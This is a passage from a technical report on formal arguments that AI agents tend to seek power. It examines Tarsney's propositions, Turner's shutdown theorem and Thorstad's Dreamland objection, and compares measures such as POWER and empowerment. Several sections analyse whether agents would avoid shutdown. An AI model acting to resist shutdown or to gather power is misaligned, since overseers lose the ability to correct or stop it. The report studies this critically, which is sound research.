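Neither distribution is admissible, because each excludes almost all of the cube of utility functions. We can fix this by giving the agent a single good outcome with probability 99% and, with probability 1%, drawing each utility independently and uniformly from the range between 0 and 1. This distribution favours no outcome, excludes no region and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes, so it meets all three conditions. An agent drawn from it chooses B with probability 66.5%. If we replace the single good outcome with a single bad one, the agent chooses A with probability 66.5%. A and B are therefore unranked rather than tied.

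Testing Proposition 3 with only independent, uniformly distributed utilities wouldn't reveal the problem. Replacing every utility by 1 minus itself reverses an agent's preference between A and B, and under that distribution both versions of the agent are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to prefer A as B. In general, the result depends on the utility of the agent's second choice, on a scale where its favourite outcome is 1 and its least favourite is 0. If the second choice is below 1/3, four of the six ways of assigning these three utilities to the outcomes favour B. Between 1/3 and 2/3, three favour each lottery, and above 2/3, four favour A.

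One step of the proof is mistaken. Tarsney claims that, for any relabelling, an agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled version as to have the opposite preference. Symmetry guarantees only that relabelling both sides of a comparison leaves its probability unchanged. If we apply the rotation to both A and B, A becomes B, but B becomes a third lottery C, with chances of 30%, 20% and 50%. So an agent is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to C, but not necessarily as likely to prefer B to A. When the agent has a single good outcome, it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C with probability 2/3 each.

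The proof of Proposition 4 uses the same step, and the same lotteries give a counterexample. A becomes a small triangle of lotteries around it if the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome by two percentage points while lowering each of the other two by one point. Relabelling turns B into A, which is in the interior of the triangle, so Proposition 4 implies that a random agent will choose the triangle more than half the time. But an agent that wants only diamonds has at most a 32% chance of getting them from the triangle and a 50% chance from B. For an agent that wants only the button, the chances are 22% and 30%. Under the distribution that gives a 99% chance of a single good outcome, a random agent chooses B at least 66% of the time.

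### Allowing only swaps

Both propositions become true if we require the relabelling to be an involution, as Turner and colleagues do. If an agent prefers some option X to its relabelled version X′, then an agent with its utilities swapped in the same way prefers X′ to X, because the swap turns X into X′ and X′ back into X. Symmetry makes the two agents equally likely. Adding lotteries to X′ can't make an agent less likely to choose that side, so permuted inclusion is weakly convergent.

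For permuted interiority, let Y be an option with X′ in its interior. Every agent that isn't totally indifferent prefers Y to X′, as the proof of Proposition 2 showed. So agents that like X′ at least as much as X prefer Y to X, and they make up at least half of all agents. Some agents with a slight preference for X over X′ also prefer Y, because what they gain from the extra room in Y is more than what they lose by leaving X. For example, swapping paperclips and diamonds turns A into a lottery with chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. Let Y be a small triangle around that lottery, of the same size as before. An agent that values paperclips at 0.51, diamonds at 0.5 and the button at 0 expects 0.405 from A and 0.408 from Y. As in the proof of Proposition 1, agents like this must have some probability, and this takes Y's share above half. (If X and X′ are the same set, there are no such agents, but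 then every agent with any preferences chooses Y.)

The repaired relation still isn't absolutely convergent, since an agent that wants only paperclips prefers A to that triangle. Tarsney's own example of this point also needs a small correction, because its higher-ranked option offers only two of the four outcomes and their mixtures. Those lotteries form a line, which has no interior in the space of lotteries over four outcomes.

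Requiring swaps stops the relation from being transitive. If D is the relabelled lottery in the last example, swapping paperclips and diamonds turns A into D, and swapping paperclips and the button turns D into B. Each swap is an involution, so A is level with D, and D is level with B. But doing both swaps in turn is a rotation, and no involution turns A into B, so the observer cannot compare A with B.

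The strict version has the same problem. The small triangle around D ranks strictly above B, and a triangle twice as large around A ranks strictly above the small one. Under every admissible distribution, a random agent is more likely than not to agree with each of these rankings. Yet if the agent almost certainly has a single good outcome, it will choose B over the large triangle around A with a probability of about two-thirds.

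So the repaired relation reliably compares pairs of options, but it isn't a ranking. Choosing a single swap in advance, such as paperclips for diamonds, and allowing no others would restore transitivity. But the observer would then be treating the button differently from the other outcomes, though nothing about the agent justifies this. Another solution is to replace relabelling with inclusion, which is transitive and unaffected by the error.

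### Splitting shutdown into many harmless states

Even with swaps alone, the observer must decide what counts as one outcome. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this to object to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He replaces the shutdown state in their example with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

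If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is best for most permutations of any reward function. Suppose it has ten states and a patient agent can also stay in any one of them forever. Together with the upper and lower states of the two rooms, 14 states then affect the agent's long-run reward. If their rewards are all different, the highest one is in Dreamland in 10/14 of the permutations, so the agent goes there in at least 71% of them. In the earlier count, it chose the single shutdown state in only a quarter of the orders.

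Rankings of lotteries can be changed in the same way. At the start, a random agent chose paperclips or diamonds over the button two times in three. Suppose the button has a light that the agent can set to red, green or blue, and the observer counts each colour as a separate outcome. The button option now offers three of the five outcomes, so a random agent chooses it three times in five. Adding a light that most agents would ignore has reversed the prediction.

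Thorstad presents the case as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorem can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then resistance to shutdown isn't much of a threat, since developers could prevent it by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Alternatively, defenders can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly. He has some sympathy with this reply, but thinks it abandons the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive to begin with. If a thousand sheep-counting states deserve no more weight than one, the mere fact that shutdown is one state can't tell us much either. (He also has a separate objection, that permutations of an agent's values reveal little about its actual motivation.)

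One can resist the first half of the dilemma. In Thorstad's example, the rooms and Dreamland are sealed off from each other, so an agent that stays out of Dreamland can never count the sheep there. A real system that avoided shutdown could usually count sheep later, or enter Dreamland once it had finished whatever else it wanted to do. If it loses nothing by waiting, staying out offers everything that going in offers. This reply relies on one option's outcomes including the other's, not on the number of states, so adding states to Dreamland doesn't affect it. But the reply doesn't work for an agent in a hurry to count sheep, because that agent would lose something by waiting.

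A finer description of outcomes can undo a verdict based on inclusion, as Gallow's grand world decisions show, but it can't reverse the verdict. If the smaller option offered everything in the larger one under the finer description, it would still do so when the observer ignored the extra detail. A finer description can, however, reverse comparisons that rely on relabelling, as the coloured lights show.

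Defenders might instead accept that Dreamland's states are alike and change what they permute. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their discussion of *Montezuma's Revenge*. There the agent's reward depends on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets it holds at the end, and they permute the values of these four kinds of item instead of giving every screen its own value. Screens that show the same items then have the same value under every permutation, however many there are. If we described Dreamland this way and all its states had the same features, enlarging it would not make it more appealing.

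Defenders can count combinations of features, which answers Thorstad's charge that they must abandon counting altogether. But they need a list of features, and the conditions on random agents don't supply one. Dreamland is a single outcome if the list has only keys, swords, torches and amulets, but it again contains an enormous number of outcomes if the list also includes the number of sheep. To choose between these lists, an observer has to know whether the agent might care about sheep.

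## Why no complete ranking exists

Neither inclusion nor relabelling ranks every pair of options. According to Tarsney's Proposition 5, no relation that does is weakly convergent, so a different definition of power can't solve the problem.

Lotteries A and B, the rotated pair in the counterexample above, show that no complete ranking exists for three outcomes. Tarsney's own example shows this for any number of outcomes from three upwards. His two options also treat every outcome alike, so the result doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled. That is less clear from A and B, which each give some outcomes better chances than others.

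### Ruling out an outcome or raising one

Suppose there are *n* possible outcomes, and each option has the agent name one of them. With the ruling-out option, the named outcome can't happen, and each of the others has a chance of 1/(*n* − 1). With the raising option, the named outcome has a chance of 3/(*n* + 2), and each of the others has a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). If the outcomes are paperclips, diamonds and the button, ruling out paperclips puts diamonds and the button at 50% each, while raising diamonds puts diamonds at 60% and the other two at 20% each.

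In the triangle of lotteries, the ruling-out option covers every lottery in which no outcome has more than a 50% chance. The raising option covers every lottery in which each outcome has at least a 20% chance. These regions are triangles with the same centre, pointing in opposite directions, so the corners of each lie outside the other and neither includes the other. Relabelling the outcomes leaves each triangle unchanged, so it can't make one include the other.

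The proof considers two types of agent and then shows that no verdict suits both.

1. An easy-to-please agent is content with every outcome but one. It gives the bad outcome utility 0 and each of the others 1. If it rules out the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it takes the raising option instead, the best it can do is raise one of the good outcomes. The bad one still has a chance of 1/(*n* + 2), so its expected utility is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It prefers to rule out.
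2. A hard-to-please agent wants one outcome and gives all the others utility 0. Raising that outcome gives it an expected utility of 3/(*n* + 2). Ruling out one of the worthless outcomes gives it only 1/(*n* − 1). The raising option is better whenever 3(*n* − 1) is greater than *n* + 2, which is true if there are at least three outcomes.
3. Some admissible distributions produce almost nothing but easy-to-please agents, and others almost nothing but hard-to-please agents.
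4. A relation that compares every pair must place ruling out at least as high as raising, or raising at least as high as ruling out. In the first case, weak convergence fails under a distribution that produces mostly hard-to-please agents. In the second, it fails under one that produces mostly easy-to-please agents.

| Number of outcomes | Easy to please: rule out | Easy to please: raise | Hard to please: rule out | Hard to please: raise |
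|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Step 3 can't use a distribution that produces only one type of agent, because that distribution isn't admissible. Mixing in a 1% chance of independent, uniform utilities fixes this, as it did for lotteries A and B. If the other 99% of agents are easy to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, at least 99% of all agents rule out an outcome. If the other 99% are hard to please, at least 99% of all agents take the raising option.

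The proof uses a single comparison between two options, so it doesn't depend on transitivity. This makes the result stronger than the failure of the repaired relabelling relation, which compared pairs reliably but couldn't combine those comparisons into a ranking. Proposition 5 excludes any rule that compares every pair of options, even if its comparisons are cyclic. It also excludes the rule that all options are equal, since two options count as equal only if a random agent is equally likely to choose either. Finally, it excludes every numerical score, including those that average an option's value over many goals, because a score must rank one of the proof's two options above the other or make them equal.

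Lowering the standard wouldn't help much. The 99% in the mixtures could be 99.99%, so the probability of ruling out an option can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Even if an observer asked only that a random agent have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the higher-ranked option, no relation that compares every pair of options would meet that standard.

### The same choice with three outcomes

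Real agents need not belong to either type. To cover the others, we can scale an agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and call the utility of the remaining outcome *m*. If *m* is 0.3, for example, the agent is indifferent between getting its middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of its best outcome and a 70% chance of its worst.

An agent that takes the ruling-out option will rule out its worst outcome, which leaves an even chance of the other two and an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/2. An agent that takes the raising option will raise the probability of its best outcome, for an expected utility of (3 + *m*)/5. Ruling out is better exactly when 5(1 + *m*) > 2(3 + *m*), which simplifies to *m* > 1/3.

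| Utility of the middle outcome (*m*) | Value of ruling out | Value of raising | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Raise |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Raise |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Rule out |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.76 | Rule out |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Rule out |

The agent's choice here doesn't depend on which outcome it likes best or least. To predict the choice, an observer has to know how likely *m* is to exceed 1/3, and the three conditions on random agents don't determine that.

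Tarsney notes that such probabilities could be calculated if utilities were independent and uniformly distributed, but leaves this to future research. The figures below are this report's own calculations. Suppose each of the three utilities is drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. Given the highest and lowest draws, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, so *m* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability that *m* exceeds 1/3 is therefore 2/3, which means that a random agent from this distribution probably rules out an outcome.

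Now suppose each utility is the square of such a draw. Squaring lowers middling values more than high ones, so it tends to move the middle outcome closer to the worst. Without squaring, an agent with draws of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has an *m* of 0.5 and rules out its worst outcome. With squaring, its utilities are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, so its *m* is 0.24/0.80, or 0.3, and it takes the raising option instead.

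To get the overall probability for the *k*th power of a draw, let *x* be the lowest draw as a fraction of the highest. The agent rules out its worst outcome if the middle draw, also as a fraction of the highest, exceeds the *k*th root of (1 + 2*x*ᵏ)/3. Given the highest draw, the other two are equally likely to fall anywhere below it, and either could be the lowest, so the probability of ruling out is

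2 ∫₀¹ [1 − ((1 + 2*x*ᵏ)/3)^(1/*k*)] d*x*.

With *k* = 1 this gives 2/3 again. It gives about 0.53 for squares and about 0.43 for cubes.

| Source of each utility | Average utility | Probability of ruling out | Probability of raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw *u* | 1/2 | 67% | 33% |
| *u* squared | 1/3 | 53% | 47% |
| *u* cubed | 1/4 | 43% | 57% |
| 1 − (1 − *u*)² | 2/3 | 76% | 24% |

All four distributions are admissible, and the prediction reverses at a power of about 2.3. A modest change in the spread of goals is therefore enough to produce the disagreement, even without the near-certainties in the proof. Not knowing an agent's goals gives no reason to prefer a draw over its cube.

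The number of outcomes matters as well. With the worst outcome still at 0 and the best at 1, let *S* be the sum of all the utilities. Ruling out is worth *S*/(*n* − 1) and raising is worth (*S* + 2)/(*n* + 2), so an agent rules out its worst outcome exactly when the others' average utility is above 2/3. With uniform draws, this has a probability of 67% for three outcomes, 50% for four, 38% for five and 11% for ten. The options also change between these cases, because the chances they offer depend on *n*.

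### The kinds of power that different goals favour

According to Tarsney, the result arises because agents with differently shaped utility functions want different sorts of power, which are hard to compare. For example, a night watchman who is satisfied as long as the building doesn't burn down is easy to please, and wants a fire extinguisher. A collector who cares only about one painting is harder to please and wants money to bid for it at auction. Unless we know what a person wants, there may be no answer to whether the extinguisher or the money gives them more power.

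How an agent's utilities are distributed matters too, not just how satisfied the agent is overall. Tarsney contrasts agents whose utilities cluster near 0 and near 1 with agents whose utilities lie close together apart from a few outliers. The first kind of agent mainly wants to be sure of getting something from the upper half, while the second wants control over the few extreme outcomes.

Two agents can rank the same options differently, as an example with four outcomes shows. In the pick-two option, the agent chooses two outcomes and gets each with probability 0.5. In the pick-one option, it chooses one outcome to get with probability 0.7 and gets each of the other three with probability 0.1. An agent with utilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0 can get an expected utility of 1 from picking two and 0.8 from picking one. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 can get 0.75 from picking two and 0.8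 from picking one. The first agent therefore prefers to pick two and the second prefers to pick one, even though both have an average utility of 0.5 and neither is obviously easier to please.

### Which assumption could go

An observer who wants a complete ranking has to assume more about the agent, compare fewer options or require less of the ranking. Dropping one of the three conditions on random agents would make agreement harder to reach, because those conditions restrict which distributions the observer has to consider. If the second condition were dropped, for example, the proof would no longer require its 1% of miscellaneous agents. Dropping the assumption that agents maximize expected utility wouldn't help either, if that only added more kinds of agent to the ones who already disagree.

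One way to compare fewer options is to allow only two outcomes, although Tarsney's framework requires at least three. If the only outcomes are paperclips and diamonds, a lottery can be described by its chance of paperclips, and an option is a range of chances, such as 40% to 70%. Half of random agents want paperclips and care only about the top of the range. The other half want diamonds and care only about the bottom. If one range is at least as long as another, being worse at one end means being better at the other, so a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. Ranking options by length is therefore complete, transitive and weakly convergent. This works because there is no middle outcome, so there is no *m* for agents to differ over. But the ranking applies only where all that matters is success or failure at one thing.

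A natural extra assumption is that every utility function is as likely as its mirror image, which replaces each utility by 1 minus itself. This would make easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents equally common. With three outcomes, it also means that most agents prefer ruling out to raising. Because *m* is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it, at least half of agents are well over the 1/3 threshold, and those with *m* between 1/3 and 1/2 bring the total to a majority.

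But the mirror condition doesn't settle the choice between picking two and picking one. Mirroring an agent with utilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0 swaps its good and bad outcomes, which only relabels them. The same is true of an agent with utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An observer who accepts the mirror condition therefore still can't tell which of these two types is more common. Adding another condition may leave similar pairs of types unresolved, unless that condition nearly specifies the whole distribution.

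The observer could fix one distribution. Every pair of options would then have a definite probability, and a relation that always favoured the likelier choice would compare them all. This still wouldn't guarantee a ranking, because the likelier choices can form a cycle, as they did with the rotated lotteries A, B and C. The prediction would also be only as good as the reasons for choosing that distribution over others.

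### Whether ignorance justifies so many distributions

The distributions in the proof look like an odd way to represent ignorance. Someone who is 99% sure that an agent wants exactly one outcome knows a lot about the agent, even without knowing which outcome. So one might accept the mathematics and still deny that an ignorant observer has to take such distributions seriously.

It is reasonable to object to extreme cases such as 99% confidence in one type of agent, but excluding them doesn't produce a complete ranking. Drawing utilities uniformly and cubing those draws give opposite predictions, though neither distribution puts anything like that much confidence in one type. The observer would need a reason to admit one and exclude the other. Tarsney declines to assume uniform or independent utilities because he thinks ignorance alone doesn't clearly justify either assumption.

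Knowing nothing may not justify uniform draws, because the probabilities depend on which quantity we draw uniformly. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, illustrates this old puzzle with Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm and so with volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres. The probability that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less is 1/2 if we spread our probability evenly over side lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes. An observer choosing whether to spread probability evenly over utilities or over their cube roots faces much the same problem.

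A defender of uniform draws could reply, and it seems correctly, that utility isn't an arbitrary scale, because the value of *m* describes which gambles an agent would take and its cube root has no comparable role. But that doesn't make all values of *m* equally likely, just as some heights are more common than others even though we know what height means. If most goals are narrow, like the collector's, low values of *m* will be common.

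Gallow, who used a particular probability distribution over desires in his own work, agreed that the choice of distribution was the place to object, and asked objectors to say which one he should use instead. The challenge is fair, since "most goals" has no clear meaning without some distribution. Proposition 5 makes it hard to answer by appealing to ignorance. Tarsney avoids naming a distribution and trusts only predictions that hold under all the admissible ones.

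An observer could reach a verdict on every pair of options by assigning probabilities to the processes that might produce the agent's goals, but ignorance gives the observer no basis for choosing those probabilities. Suppose the observer thinks that goals come either from a process that produces easy-to-please agents or from one that produces hard-to-please agents. Any average of admissible distributions is also admissible, so the observer could average over the two processes. If the observer gives the first process a probability of 60%, the agent will rule out an outcome with a probability of about 60%. An observer who started from 40% would make the opposite prediction.

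Instead of averaging the admissible distributions, an observer with imprecise beliefs could keep the whole set and make a prediction only where they agree, which is what convergence amounts to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys models of belief that don't reduce everything to a single precise distribution, and reports that some people see them as a natural way round the difficulties of the standard model. Keeping the whole set reflects how little the observer knows, but it leaves her unable to predict the choice between ruling out and raising, even if somebody offers her a bet on it.

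So far the argument has granted that the observer should at least treat all outcomes alike, but this condition can also lead to a contradiction. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, gives an example. If you have no idea what colour something is, you might be indifferent between its being red and its being some other colour, and give red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, and the total is more than 1. Tarsney avoids the contradiction by fixing the set of outcomes in advance, but then someone has to decide what belongs in the set.

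Thorstad objects to the symmetry itself. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, outcomes he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him prefer to rob her. He denies that he could easily have turned out that way, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of AI agents with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably well-chosen training environments, and concludes that we can learn little about an agent from facts about most permutations without further assumptions about how it learned its values.

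Tarsney doesn't dispute this. He says he has given no argument for regarding the goals of future AI agents as random or close to it. His result is about what an observer can infer without knowing where an agent's goals came from, and he concludes that any notion of power defined on that basis will either leave some pairs uncompared or fail to predict choices. Knowing more about an agent's history could settle some of those pairs. If developers had trained an agent to prevent one particular disaster and to be relaxed about everything else, we would expect it to rule out that disaster. But that prediction would rely on knowing something about the agent's final goals, and it wouldn't apply to an agent with a different history.

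## Numerical measures that rank every option

Any rule that gives each option a number ranks all the options, and researchers have proposed several such rules as measures of power, freedom or flexibility. Proposition 5 implies that each measure will sometimes disagree with what a random agent is likely to choose. So we need to know what we have to decide before calculating each measure, and how well its ranking matches agents' choices. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

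### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power an agent has in a state by averaging, over many reward functions, how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- γ is the discount rate, as in the two-room example.
- V\*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent with reward function R can expect if it starts in state s.
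- R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- E is the average over a stated probability distribution of reward functions.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average. The weights on future steps are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

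If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw from that range. In the two-room example, an agent in the shutdown state can only stay there, so that state's POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent in the lower state of the right-hand room can stay or move up for good, so that state's POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The lower state on the left falls in between, at 0.61 when γ is 1/2, because an agent there can visit the upper state only every other step.

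The formula needs a discount rate, γ, and a distribution of rewards, and changing either can reverse a comparison. Suppose an agent can start in one of two positions. From the near position, it can move at once into either of two permanent states. From the far position, it must first spend a step in a corridor, and can then choose among four permanent states. If rewards are independent and uniform, the near position has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. For the far position, the corridor's average reward of 1/2 has a weight of 1 − γ, and the average reward of the best permanent state, 4/5, has a weight of γ. The far position's POWER is therefore 0.5 + 0.3γ, which exceeds 2/3 only if γ is above 5/9.

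| Discount rate | POWER, near position | POWER, far position | Share of agents better off in the far position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 62% |

The last column ignores the rewards of the two starting positions, as POWER does. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals usually doesn't know how patient it is either, so can't tell which row applies. At a discount rate of 0.6, the far position has more POWER, although slightly more than half of agents would do better in the near one.

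Changing the distribution has a similar effect. If every reward is the cube of a uniform draw and γ is 1/2, the far position scores 0.41 and the near position 0.40, which reverses the order in the table. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution, and point out that shutdown has the highest POWER if the only reward is for being shut down. Their theorems therefore compare POWER across most permutations of a distribution instead of relying on one.

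They also prove that POWER changes little when an agent makes a move it can immediately undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount rate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So for patient agents, POWER mainly distinguishes between moves that are hard to reverse.

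### The average chance of bringing about an event

Tarsney suggests a measure that needs no discount rate. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "paperclips or diamonds". For each event, the measure takes the highest probability that any of the agent's strategies would give it, then averages these probabilities over all events. He offers the measure only as an example of a complete ranking that roughly fits the ordinary idea of power.

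Three outcomes give eight events, including the impossible event with no outcomes and the certain event with all three. His two options from the proof of Proposition 5 compare as follows.

| Kind of event | Number of events | Best chance, ruling out | Best chance, raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One outcome | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two outcomes | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All three outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
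| Average over the eight events | | 0.6875 | 0.65 |

The measure therefore ranks ruling out above raising. It depends implicitly on goals, because the best chance of an event is also the option's value to an agent that gives every outcome in the event utility 1 and every other outcome 0. Averaging over events amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides whether each outcome is good or bad. Of the six possible agents with any preference, three are easy to please and prefer ruling out, and three are hard to please and prefer raising, so an observer who believed in the coin tosses would think the two choices equally likely. Ruling out still gets the higher score because each agent that prefers it gains 0.2, while each agent that prefers raising gains only 0.1.

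The comparison also depends on the number of outcomes. With four outcomes the two options tie, and with five, raising is ahead by 0.634 to 0.617. Dividing an outcome into finer ones can also change the ranking. A choice between paperclips and diamonds scores 0.75, and having the button pressed for certain scores 0.5. If the observer counts the three colours of the button's light as separate outcomes, the button option scores 0.875.

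The measure can even give two options the same score when inclusion ranks one above the other. The earlier counterexample used three rotated lotteries, whose chances of paperclips, diamonds and the button are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for A, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for B and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) for C. Suppose one option is a choice among these three lotteries, and a larger option is a choice among all six orderings of the same chances. Both options let the agent give any single outcome a 50% chance and any pair an 80% chance, so both score 0.6125. But an agent that likes diamonds best and paperclips second wants a 0.5 chance of diamonds, 0.3 of paperclips and 0.2 of the button, which only the larger option offers. If no agent values two outcomes equally, half of all agents strictly prefer the larger option and the rest are indifferent. A random agent would choose the larger option three times in four.

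### High average value and likely choice

When the final outcomes are permanent states that an agent enters at the next step, POWER is the average value of an option across the agent's possible goals. This is perhaps the most natural numerical measure. Someone about to receive a random goal from a known distribution should choose the option with the highest average value if they want to maximize expected utility.

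Predicting what an agent with a settled goal will do requires knowing how many agents gain from an option, whereas the average depends on how much they gain. Suppose again that there are three outcomes and that each utility is the cube of a uniform draw. The best outcome is worth 0.5 on average, the middle one 0.2 and the worst 0.05. Ruling out the worst outcome leaves an even chance of the other two, for an average value of (0.5 + 0.2)/2, or 0.35. Raising the probability of the best outcome to 60%, with a 20% chance of each of the others, gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05, which is also 0.35. Although the two options have the same average value, about 57% of these agents choose the second. The averages are equal because the other 43% each gain about 1.3 times as much from getting the option they prefer.

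A small change to the distribution of utilities breaks the tie and makes the two measures disagree. If each utility is a uniform draw raised to the power 2.5, ruling out has a higher average value than raising (0.394 versus 0.390), but about 52% of agents choose raising.

An average also requires a common scale for different agents' utilities, and the agents' choices don't determine one. Rescaling each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1 wouldn't change any agent's choices, but it can change the ranking. With cubed draws, the two options would no longer tie, because ruling out would score 0.672 and raising 0.669.

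### Economists' rankings of menus

Economists have studied formulas of this kind since the 1970s, usually to describe one person choosing a menu today from which she will pick an item later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who like any menu at least as much as every smaller menu it contains. Such a person may strictly prefer a menu of fish and steak to either dish alone, which makes no sense if she already knows what she will want. Kreps showed that rankings of this kind, under mild conditions, fit someone who is uncertain about her future tastes. As Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) explain in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, the formula adds up, over the possible tastes *s*, the value of the best item on the menu *x*:

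V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), with the maximum taken over the items b in x.

With final goals in place of tastes and options in place of menus, this is average value again, apart from a constant factor. But Kreps began with a complete ranking and asked which tastes could explain it, whereas Tarsney's observer has only the possible goals and wants a ranking.

The simplest way to rank every menu is to count its items. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms about freedom imply this rule, which they call naive. To see how axioms like these can lead to counting, suppose that all one-item menus offer equal freedom, that a second item always adds some, and that adding the same new item to two menus never changes their order. Tea alone then offers as much freedom as coffee alone, so tea and juice offer as much as coffee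 and juice. Repeating this reasoning shows that menus of the same length offer equal freedom and that longer menus offer more than shorter ones.

Dekel and his coauthors use counting to show how little we can learn about tastes from a ranking of ordinary menus. With three items, two different accounts both rank menus by the number of items they contain. Each account has three possible tastes, and a menu's total is the sum of the values that each taste gives to its best item on the menu. In the first account, each taste values a different item at 2 and the other two at 1. In the second, each taste values its favourite at 2, its second choice at 1 and its last choice at 0, and each item takes each of these places once. Both accounts give all three items a total of 6 and any two items a total of 5, while every single item gets 4 in the first account and 3 in the second.

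The two accounts can give different totals once menus can contain lotteries. Take a menu with item 1 and an even chance of item 2 or item 3, and add an even chance of item 1 or item 2. In the first account the total stays at 5, because the new lottery doesn't improve on the best existing option under any of the tastes. In the second it rises from 4.5 to 5, because the new lottery is the best option under a taste that ranks item 2 first and item 1 second. Dekel and colleagues prove that a ranking of menus of lotteries determines an essentially unique set of possible tastes, provided each taste follows expected utility.

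The options in this report are sets of lotteries, and anyone who ranks all of them with a formula like Kreps's takes a position on which goals are possible, whether or not they mean to. But the ranking doesn't determine how common each goal is. Doubling an agent's utilities and halving its probability leaves its contribution to the total unchanged, although half as many agents now make its choices. An observer therefore can't infer how likely each choice is from average values alone.

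Counting lotteries wouldn't help, because an agent with two lotteries can mix them in infinitely many ways. Counting only an option's corners avoids this problem but conflicts with inclusion. A choice among all six orderings of 50%, 30% and 20% has six corners, while Tarsney's raising option has three. But the raising option contains all six of those lotteries, so no agent would lose by taking it instead.

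### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that doesn't mention goals at all. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later detect. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication. Suppose the agent picks its actions at random and you see only the result. Mutual information is the number of bits you learn, on average, about which actions the agent picked. Empowerment is the most you could learn if the agent randomized in the most informative way:

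Empowerment = max I(A; S′), with the maximum taken over probability distributions of actions A, where S′ is the later sensor state.

When actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether you would rather own a corkscrew than not. Most people would, even without planning to open any particular bottle, and Salge and his colleagues think empowerment captures this sort of general preparedness. From this point of view, an agent with zero empowerment is the same as a dead one, because it can't affect anything it can perceive.

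Measuring empowerment still requires choosing how many steps ahead to look. In the first example used to introduce the measure, an agent in a maze can move one square in any of four directions or stay still. From the centre of a closet shaped like a plus sign, it can reach five squares in one step, for an empowerment of 2.3 bits. From the middle of a long corridor, it can reach only three, or 1.6 bits. Over three steps, it can reach seven squares in the corridor, or 2.8 bits, but still only five in the closet. Changing the number of steps reverses the ranking, much as changing the discount rate did for POWER.

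Empowerment also depends on which sensors someone chooses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a sensor as selecting the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as relative to a time horizon, a convention about resolution and an energy cost. If the sensors can't detect colours, the button with the coloured light has an empowerment of 0 bits, while a choice of paperclips or diamonds has 1 bit. With colour sensors, the button has 1.6 bits and ranks higher.

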